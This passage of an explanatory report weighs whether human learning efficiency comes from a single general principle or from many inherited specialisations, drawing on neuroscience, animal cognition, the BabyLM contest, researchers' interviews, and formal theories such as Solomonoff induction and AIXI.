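One brain area would have the best chance of taking over another's function very early in life, yet Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. Some learn to speak normally after damage to the left side of the brain, which is usually dominant for language. But the areas that compensate are the matching ones on the right, which already contribute to language in healthy people. This counts against a fully interchangeable cortex, though less strongly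 than it seems, because a severe stroke also destroys the long-distance connections that a replacement area would need.

Selective losses are weaker evidence about how regions came to differ, because destroying one of several identical computers would also lose only the work on that computer. Literate adults have an area that responds strongly to written words and lies in much the same place in everyone. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen named it the visual word form area. Damage to it can leave people unable to read fluently. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so natural selection can't have built a region for it, and learning must have specialised a region that evolved for something else.

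The same doubt applies to behaviour found in every culture. Nielsen lists music, dance, pronouns and swear words among the universals that people cite as evidence of hardwired mechanisms. Some of these may well be inborn, but others could be universal because people everywhere learn in similar ways and need to do similar things.

### Ready-made behaviour

Learning can't explain what an animal does before it has had time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they are born. Zador describes a clear case in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Their genes must somehow encode a tendency to dig a particular kind of burrow.

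Zador explains why evolution would favour abilities that are present at birth. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month. Learning is worth the delay only when it makes the adults perform better, as it can when conditions change within a lifetime. An animal that eats fruit might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

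Inborn wiring and learning often work together. Rats have "place cells", neurons that become active at particular locations, and these cells form a map the first time a young rat explores outside the nest. The ability to form a map is inborn, but the contents of each map depend on where the rat goes. Zador thinks people may learn faces and language in a similar way, building on inherited circuits. How much these circuits reduce the data that people need is a separate question.

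Zador concludes that animals don't have blank brains with a general-purpose learning algorithm, and that a machine will need a brain-like structure to match human abilities. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the case for the second is much weaker. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and language models structured very differently from a brain have since far surpassed that level.

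### The genomic bottleneck

The genome has to encode inborn behaviour, but it is far too small to list the neural connections behind it. Zador calls this restriction the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it may be useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are more likely to be generic and to work in new situations.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly they should connect. They trained the large network on a task for a few steps, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, used the small network's output as the large network's new starting weights, and repeated the process.

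The large network for recognising handwritten digits had about 636,000 parameters and the "genome" had about 2,000, a 322-fold compression. The genome produced a network that identified 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98% with full training and 10% by guessing. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed almost perfect even with about 3,500-fold compression.

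So a short set of wiring rules can encode a complex ability, but the rules did not always help with other tasks. A network built from the digit genome learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Transfer from photographs of objects to pictures of house numbers worked better. Compressed versions of the early layers, which detect simple features, sped up learning more than direct copies did. The last layers were too specific to the old task and slowed learning down.

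The experiment is a poor model of evolution in one respect, because what each network learned went back into its genome, and animals don't inherit what their parents learned through their genes. But it does show that a few thousand numbers can hold a specialist skill, which is why we can't tell from the size of the human genome whether the brain has one mechanism or many.

### Birds, mammals and octopuses

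If evolution produced similar brains more than once, that might suggest a common principle. Birds are the obvious test case. Ravens plan ahead, crows use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds, yet birds have no six-layered neocortex. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one (*Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, 2025).

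Biologists disagreed for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited similar brain circuits from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge has circuits like those of the mammalian neocortex, and concluded that both groups inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different parts of the developing brain, which suggested separate origins. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and left no trace of its brain.

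Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 combined these lines of evidence. In one of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied chicks, mice and geckos. All three animals process sensory information with a chain of three kinds of neuron. The first receives signals from the thalamus, the second combines them, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. To compare the order in which these neurons form in chicks and mice, the researchers injected chick embryos at different stages with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons.

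In the chicks' dorsal ventricular ridge, the receiving neurons formed first, whereas in mice other kinds of neuron form before them. The circuits also grew from different parts of the embryonic brain. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals had evolved these similarly arranged circuits separately.

The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mice and reptiles. But outside the hippocampus, their excitatory neurons, which carry signals onwards, have diverged. Bastienne Zaremba, who led the study, told Quanta Magazine that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types." The third study found that people, mice and chickens nevertheless share some of the DNA that controls how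 these regions develop.

The two origins were therefore not fully independent. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) argues that the common ancestor probably already had all the main subdivisions of the pallium, the part of the brain that contains both structures. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) stresses that many cell populations have changed little, even where their layout has changed greatly. Birds and mammals started with much the same brain regions and cells, which makes it less surprising that they evolved similar structures.

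Octopuses are a more demanding test, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived well over 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from aquariums, yet their brains look nothing like ours apart from being made of neurons. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain, but outside the vertebrates "it's a wild west".

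Animals can converge because they face the same problem or because the problem has only one good solution. Similar behaviour is evidence only of a shared problem, since any animal that depends on scattered food will benefit from a good memory, however its memory works. Similar internal machinery is better evidence of a shared solution, particularly if the animals built it from different parts. Bird and mammal circuits show this kind of similarity to some extent, but octopus circuits, on present evidence, do not. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues used mathematical modelling to argue that similar functional constraints had shaped the bird and mammal circuits.

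The circuit that converged in birds and mammals processes sensory information. *Conscious birds*, a review, reports that birds have layers, columns and repeated circuits in their sensory areas but not in the rest of the pallium. A crow's ability to plan therefore can't depend on a layered cortex throughout the pallium. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence has only one fixed design. Brains with very different anatomies could still change their connections according to the same learning rule, and the 2025 studies did not examine how animals learn.

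### General intelligence in animals

Psychologists also look for a common mechanism by checking whether individuals who do well on one test do well on others. In people, they usually do. The general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for the most variation in scores across many tests. If an animal's abilities all came from separate specialised mechanisms, we might expect a mouse's skill in a maze to predict little about its other abilities.

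In *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed studies of rodents and primates and found them consistent with general intelligence, though they wanted further tests of whether the statistical factor measured it. They also accepted that animals can have specialised mechanisms. In their view, some specialised skills develop automatically with fixed content, while others begin as general learning and become automatic with practice. Reading in people fits the second description well.

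Critics question both the size of the effect and its meaning. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-human Animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They considered this fairly weak support for general intelligence, and warned that the usual methods for extracting a general factor can give spurious results. Differences in health, stress or motivation could also make one animal do better than another on every test.

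A general factor can appear even without a general mechanism, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. If a mind has 100 independent, equally important mechanisms and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25. Their scores will then have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. If each test drew on only 18 or 19 mechanisms, the correlation would be close to the one Poirier and colleagues found.

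The lack of a general factor wouldn't rule out a shared mechanism. These studies measure differences between individuals, so they can't detect a mechanism that works equally well in all of them. Every mouse might learn by the same procedure, but that procedure would contribute to a general factor only if some mice had a better version of it.

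## Do people learn from less data because of a better method or because of inheritance?

A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to pre-train a language model. People might have a better way of learning, based on a principle that AI researchers have yet to find. Or evolution might have given them a head start, in which case the explanation could be a long inheritance with no compact principle behind it.

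### How big the gap is

Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, estimates that a person encounters about 100 million words, while a modern language model trains on about ten trillion, or 100,000 times as many. Someone who reached 100 million words by the age of 13 would have heard or read about 21,000 a day. Ganguli estimates that a person would need about 240,000 years to read the model's training data. Patel, in his October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, *AGI is still a decade away*, says Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the ratio lower, at 1,000 to 10,000, probably because training sets have grown since the first BabyLM Challenge in 2023.

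The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which learn far more facts than any child. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply. A count of words also leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Ganguli doubts that this sensory data explains the whole gap. It's hard to see how watching more scenes and objects would give people the mathematical ability to get from Newton to Einstein in ten generations.

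### What a model can learn from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. The limit is 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the contest is in its fourth edition and has added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous edition's results. The organisers offered text that included 29 million words of speech addressed to children, along with children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles. Entrants could train their models on their text about ten times over. One test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher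 probability. Some of the small models did about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

They did worse at almost everything else. On GLUE, a set of tasks that require understanding a passage, they fell short of both Llama and people. On a test of basic world knowledge, their scores never rose far above the 50% that guessing would give. They also lacked robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the circuits for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times a child's total.

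So a network with no inherited grammar can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. This weakens one traditional argument for inheritance, that children hear too little to learn grammar without being born with some of it. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion from the first BabyLM contest, but add that the models do not yet learn by mechanisms a child could plausibly use.

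The contest also gives some encouragement to people looking for a better method. The best entries changed what the model had to predict or how its parts fit together, and in the text-only tracks the organisers saw no strong relationship between compute and performance. One successful entry hid the words the model had most trouble predicting and trained it to fill them in. But in the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat the previous year's winner. A separate Chinese contest in 2026 attracted 18 teams, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes three quite different approaches among its top entries. One was designed around the Chinese writing system, so it is useful but not a general principle of learning.

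### What the two explanations claim

People inherit their way of learning, so a better method and a head start aren't strict alternatives. The disagreement is over how much people inherit and how specific it is. They might inherit a short, general procedure that helps with almost any subject, which engineers could copy once they had found it. Or they might inherit many separate expectations, about faces or falling objects, for example, each useful in its own area. Engineers would then have to rebuild those expectations piece by piece or repeat some of the evolutionary search that produced them.

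Ganguli adds a third possibility, that people are taught better than machines. He imagines raising a child by showing them random sentences from the internet and revealing the next word each time. No child could learn much that way. Parents and schools choose what to teach and in what order, children do small experiments, and books pass on what earlier generations thought worth knowing.

The BabyLM results give only limited support to simple versions of this idea. Arranging the training text in a planned order was the most popular approach in 2025, but it was not among the most effective. The contest also had a track in which a larger model taught the small model by commenting on its writing. That track produced some good models, but ordinary training on natural text worked better overall.

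### Skills too new for evolution

Sutskever made the best-known case for an undiscovered method in November 2025. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem with them. Patel distinguished two parts of the problem, that models need far more examples than people do and that they are harder to teach. A researcher can train a student by talking, sharing code and demonstrating their own thinking, without designing a scored exercise for each step.

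Sutskever first considered evolution, which he thinks is a strong explanation for skills that are old. Our ancestors needed to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have given us an "unbelievable prior" (what a learner expects before seeing any data) for these skills. People quickly pick up new physical skills in the real world, whereas robots needed huge amounts of simulated practice to become dexterous. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but starts with excellent vision. Sutskever recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, even though a five-year-old is mostly at home and sees little variety.

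Models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and programming, but he thought people were still much better at learning them. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he inferred, their ability to learn probably doesn't come from a complicated prior, and they may "have just better machine learning, period".

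Sutskever and Patel discussed two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. They agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more. The example shows that a student who practises more need not generalise better, but it doesn't explain where good generalisation comes from. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever replied that some people just have the "it" factor.

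He was more specific about how people learn without a teacher to score them. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Learner drivers can similarly sense when they are driving badly and correct themselves straight away.

Sutskever suspects that emotions are part of the human value function and that evolution built them in. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Emotions are fairly simple, and Sutskever thinks this is why they still work in a world so unlike the one they evolved in. (Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is an exception, since it misleads people who have plenty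 of food.)

This part of his account supports the inheritance explanation. If emotions guide learning as he suggests, people learn well partly because of something specific that mammals evolved. He avoids a contradiction by treating value functions as a way to save time. He thinks a system without one could do everything that a system with one could, only more slowly, so poor generalisation must have some other cause. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely. He also allowed that human neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make the principle harder to reproduce.

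The argument from recent skills is incomplete, because a new skill can depend on abilities that evolved long before it, as reading does. Mathematics might similarly draw on an ancient sense of space and quantity, and programming on language and planning. People also invented mathematical notation and programming languages, and presumably abandoned the versions they found too hard. Code may be easy for us to learn partly because we designed it to suit abilities we already had.

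Sutskever's argument does establish the narrower point that whatever people bring to programming must be general enough to work on a subject none of their distant ancestors encountered, since evolution can't have prepared them for programming in particular. That could be one learning principle or a collection of broad expectations, such as that causes come before effects and that large problems can be split into smaller ones.

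### Pre-training as a crude kind of evolution

Karpathy is more inclined to credit evolution. He told Patel that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned to do by trial and error. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, which gives the models knowledge and ability to start from. Karpathy calls this pre-training "crappy evolution" and compares the resulting models to ghosts rather than animals.

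If he is right, we shouldn't count all ten trillion words against the model, because pre-training has to replace both evolution and childhood. A fairer test would be how much data a model needs after pre-training to learn something new. Patel calculated that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters can store about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training data, but keeps about 320 kilobytes in its working memory for each token in a prompt, or 35 million times as much. His calculation measures storage rather than learning, but models do often learn a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt.

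The BabyLM results support Karpathy here. Models trained on 100 million words can't reliably learn from examples in a prompt, while models trained on trillions can. So pre-training, like evolution, is a slow process that produces a faster learner. Karpathy thinks this learner may even work by running something like a small training procedure inside its own layers.

He also thinks pre-training gives a model knowledge and, separately, makes it intelligent. He would like to remove most of the knowledge, since he thinks models rely on it too heavily, and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. A small core that worked in every subject would be close to the compact principle Sutskever is looking for, even if developers needed trillions of words to find it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, doubts that such a core exists. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*,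 he argues that knowledge is hard to separate from intelligence, and that a version of himself who knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb".

### Is the genome too small to carry knowledge?

Patel raised an objection to Karpathy's comparison. The weights of a trained model are equivalent to a finished brain, but evolution has to pass everything on through about three gigabytes of DNA. He concluded that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, and doesn't really give us the knowledge. (At two bits for each base pair, the limit is really about 750 megabytes.)

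The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, but it can still carry knowledge. Mowshowitz replies that evolution does provide a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. The burrowing of deer mice and the skills in Shuvaev and colleagues' artificial genomes are examples. The human genome has room for many such skills. It also has room for a learning method, since Karpathy's complete training program is only 200 lines long.

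The size of the genome does rule out one kind of head start. Suppose a learner has to pick out one possibility from 2ᴷ that are equally likely. It needs K bits of evidence, and if it inherited those K bits, it would save exactly that much. At about one bit per letter, or five bits per word, the whole genome could replace this many words of evidence:

6 billion bits ÷ 5 bits per word = 1.2 billion words

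That is 12 times what a child hears, but only about 0.01% of ten trillion words. Inheritance couldn't close the gap just by storing answers, even if every gene were devoted to language.

Inheritance could still close the gap by helping a child get more out of each word. The calculation assumes a learner that wastes no evidence, and neural networks waste a lot. In image recognition, for example, designers often build in the rule that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. This rule takes a line or two to state, and it saves the network from learning every pattern again in every position. A short rule can therefore save far more data than its length would suggest.

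Such a rule is both a learning method and an inheritance, so Patel's distinction between them doesn't hold. We can't tell from the size of the genome whether people have one very good rule or thousands of modest ones. Ganguli's suggestion about brains implies that there are several. The cortex, the cerebellum and other parts of the vertebrate brain each have their own learning rules, and vertebrates have kept this arrangement for about 500 million years. He thinks it may help explain why they learn from less data than a uniform network does.

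### The cost of starting again

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, rejects imitation as a starting point. He argues that babies and animals learn from their own experience, not by copying examples of correct behaviour, since nobody can show a baby how to twitch its muscles. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" advises researchers to rely on methods that improve with more computation instead of on human knowledge.

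Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, objects that this requires vastly more computation. He argues that human text contains the compressed results of billions of years of evolution, and that even babies inherit brains already adapted for language and social learning. Relearning all of this from scratch might take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, whereas current models use about 10²⁶. Trask would instead give models access to more inherited knowledge, including medical records and company data, while letting the owners keep control of their data.

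His estimate is probably much too high. He assumes about 10³⁰ living organisms over 4.5 billion years, so to reach 10⁵⁰ operations, each would have to perform roughly 700 per second, and nearly all were microbes without a nervous system. But even if the true figure were a million billion times smaller, it would still be a billion times the computation developers use to train a model today. A stronger reply is that evolution was a wasteful search, so an engineer could use less computation than it did.

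Sutton said in a 2026 conversation, published as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that he emphasises learning only because everyone else neglects it. He added that robots would not all have to start from nothing, because their owners could copy one that had already learned a great deal and let each copy continue from there. Copying would avoid relearning the same things, but it doesn't address Trask's main point that some machine has to learn them first.

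### A learner that never stops

In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left the research company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's aim as building intelligence from experience instead of large datasets. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*.

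The lab's founding argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. The world contains many other agents, and two equally complex minds can't hold complete models of each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on severe approximations, and the best one depends on the part of the world the agent is in. When its situation changes, it has to learn again. Most language models can't do this, because their weights stay fixed once people start to use them. Javed gave the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet.

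*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes part of this argument more exact by treating the agent as a computation running inside its environment, so the environment necessarily has the greater capacity. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out this argument alongside a rival view that large models trained on enough varied data converge on the same underlying picture of reality. On that view, an agent trained this way could handle new situations without further learning.

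Sutton and Javed's two main technical ideas are to give each of a network's weights its own learning speed and to keep adding new units with random weights, retaining the useful ones. Training normally adjusts all the weights at a similar pace, so a new lesson can overwrite old ones. If the system learned a separate speed for each weight from experience, most weights would hardly move when something new came along. The new units are needed because a network's initial randomness gets used up during training. *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk by Sutton, adds a series of steps in which the agent forms its own concepts, sets itself tasks based on them, and uses what it learns to plan.

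The big world hypothesis, if true, is a good reason to keep learning, but it doesn't explain why people need so little data. A system could learn throughout its life and still learn slowly. The hypothesis is even a reason to value inheritance, since nobody can learn enough about a big world in one lifetime. Learning how to learn is the part of Oak's plan that bears on the data gap. If a machine could learn from its own experience which weights should change quickly, it would acquire in one lifetime some of the biases that animals get from evolution. Sutton hoped in 2026 to have the two ideas working well together within a couple of years. He described the goal to Sequoia Capital as "a single design" with many minds, each learning different things, which in this report's terms is a single training recipe.

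### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out how much inheritance matters, researchers need to vary it while keeping experience the same. Nobody can raise a child without an inheritance, but researchers can do something similar with networks. They could extend Shuvaev and colleagues' method by running a search over many languages and tasks and compressing the results into artificial genomes of different lengths, from a few thousand bits to the 6 billion of a human genome. They could then grow a network from each genome, give it as much data as a child gets on subjects the search had not included, and measure how much of that data it needed to reach a fixed score.

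If there is a compact principle, a short genome should greatly reduce the data needed for every new subject, and longer genomes should add little. If people depend on a long inheritance, the data needed should fall gradually as the genome grows, and each addition should help mainly with subjects like those used in the search. The researchers would have to count everything the network started with, including the code for its architecture, because omitting any of it could make a long inheritance look short.

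A companion experiment could give people two versions of an unfamiliar task, equal in formal complexity. Ordinary expectations, such as that hidden objects still exist and that things close together are related, would hold in the first version but not in the second. A general learning method should give people an advantage over models in both versions, while inherited expectations should help only in the first. Adults have also learned these expectations from experience, so a difference between the versions would not by itself prove that the expectations were inborn. Tests on newborn animals raised in artificial surroundings could help settle that.

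Shuvaev and colleagues have already run a small version of the network experiment. As we would expect of a specialised inheritance, their genome for recognising digits did not help networks learn to recognise clothes, but their genome for photographs transferred better to a new task.

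## Can general intelligence be written down as a formula?

The estimate of how many words a genome could replace assumed a learner that makes full use of its evidence. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described exactly how such a learner would make predictions. Marcus Hutter later extended the theory to agents that act, and in 2007 he and Shane Legg used it to define intelligence. Theirs is the best-known formula for intelligence, although nobody can calculate its value. Researchers still propose others, such as the equations in Hochberg's *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024), which are meant to cover everything from physical systems to people.

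### A perfect predictor

Solomonoff's method, now called Solomonoff induction, predicts how a sequence will continue. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. People choose 10 because "add 2 each time" is a simpler rule. They are applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data.

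Solomonoff made this principle exact by treating every explanation as a computer program. His method starts with all possible programs, discards those that contradict the data so far, and takes a weighted combination of the predictions of the rest. A program *l* bits long has weight 2⁻ˡ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. If "add 2" took 10 bits to write and the longer formula took 30, "add 2" would have about a million times as much weight.

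If the rule behind a sequence of 0s and 1s takes 20 bits to write down, the learner will make at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence is. To see why, suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence, and the learner always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2⁻ᴷ, because the true program has that weight and is never eliminated. The total can therefore halve at most K times, so the learner makes at most K mistakes.

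No computer can carry out this method in full. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, and no algorithm can calculate it in every case. To be sure a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. We can show that data have a short description by finding one, but we usually can't prove that no shorter one exists.

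### From prediction to action

Legg and Hutter consider an agent that repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one of their examples, the agent earns money if it correctly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, but an agent that noticed a bias in the coins would do better to change its guess. They think almost any game, puzzle or test can take this form.

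They define the universal intelligence of an agent as:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
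- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, in the language of a chosen computer called the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The score is a weighted average of the agent's expected reward in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complicated one. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it would earn a little reward in almost every environment. Planning ahead also raises the score. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide on which the agent earns a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing,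 and 16 times the resting reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. Before every action, AIXI weighs all computable environments by their simplicity and by how well they predicted what has happened so far. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In effect, it combines Solomonoff induction with perfect planning. Hutter's shortest account of AIXI is two pages long.

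AIXI cannot be run, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible to compute. An agent's exact score cannot be calculated for the same reason. Even if somebody supplied all the complexities, comparing every possible future would take an impractical amount of computation. As a definition, though, AIXI seems to be the perfect recipe some people are looking for, since it is short, covers every kind of task and has the highest possible score.

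### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, but this makes little difference to Solomonoff induction. Any general-purpose computer can run another computer's programs with a translator, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length to any program, and at most that many mistakes to the predictor's total.

The choice of language matters more when we compare agents. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and two agents. One agent earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and the other does the reverse. In the first language, the shortest description of A is 1 bit long and that of B is 3 bits. The second language swaps the lengths.

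| | Score in the first language | Score in the second language |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is good at A | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 |
| Agent that is good at B | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |

The ranking reverses even though the agents and environments have not changed. Legg and Hutter knew this could happen, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

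Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of weighting can have a drastic effect, even on AIXI. They took an ordinary weighting of environments and an arbitrary computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), then gave most of the weight to one extra environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but once the agent deviates, it gives no further reward. They called the resulting weighting a "dogmatic prior".

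For example, the extra environment might have a probability of about 99%. The agent never finds evidence against this environment while following the policy, because the environment looks normal until the agent disobeys. Disobeying can earn a reward only if the extra environment isn't real, so its expected value is at most about 0.01. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. If the task is to predict binary digits and the policy gets every third one right, AIXI will get only a third right, while someone tossing a coin would get about half.

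AIXI can therefore score close to the lowest possible value if we build it with one language and measure it with another. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, also scores almost as high as possible in some language. Excluding languages that need long translators doesn't solve the problem. In the example, a translator of only 7 bits would be enough to run ordinary programs in the dogmatic language. The translator in the other direction would be longer, but to limit its length, somebody would still have to choose an ordinary language to start from. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

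Prediction doesn't have this problem because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so a mistaken assumption can keep it from taking the actions that would reveal the mistake. Researchers can add a rule that makes the agent explore, and one such agent eventually performs as well as possible on average in any computable environment, whatever the language. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by falling into a trap where no action leads anywhere better.

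Intelligence realists need a common scale for success in different environments. The Legg and Hutter measure provides one, but it depends on a choice of language, and nobody has found a uniquely natural choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It accepts judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify giving simple environments more weight.

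### Why every learner needs assumptions

Treating all possibilities as equally likely, the obvious way to avoid choosing a weighting, makes learning impossible. David Wolpert and other researchers proved this in the 1990s in the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose there are three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and a learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. There are eight ways to label the inputs, and we can compare two opposite rules on all of them.

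| Labels seen | Labellings that fit | "Repeat the last label" is right for | "Reverse the last label" is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each rule is right for four of the eight labellings. Any other rule would do equally well, because exactly two labellings fit whatever the learner has seen, and they disagree about the third input. Wolpert's theorem extends this result to any number of inputs. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learner's accuracy on unseen cases is 50%.

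Some critics argue that these theorems rule out universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. This answers the mathematical objection but leaves open whether their weighting resembles the real world.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data follow simple patterns, at least roughly. Random data can almost never be compressed much. At most about one random string in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than itself. Real data usually have much shorter descriptions, so a learner that prefers simple patterns has an advantage in many subjects at once.

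They tested this by rearranging tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and giving them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, so any bias towards visual patterns should have been useless. The networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones. They also calculated an upper limit on the networks' error rate from how far the networks could be compressed, and this accounted for most of the networks' success on new cases. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 was far more likely to generate simple number sequences than complicated ones. Even untrained models with random weights had some bias towards simplicity.

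These results suggest that one broad inductive bias can serve many subjects, which is hard to reconcile with Tooby's iron law. But preferring real labels to random ones is a low standard. A more specialised bias might still produce better results or need less data.

### Skill and what it costs

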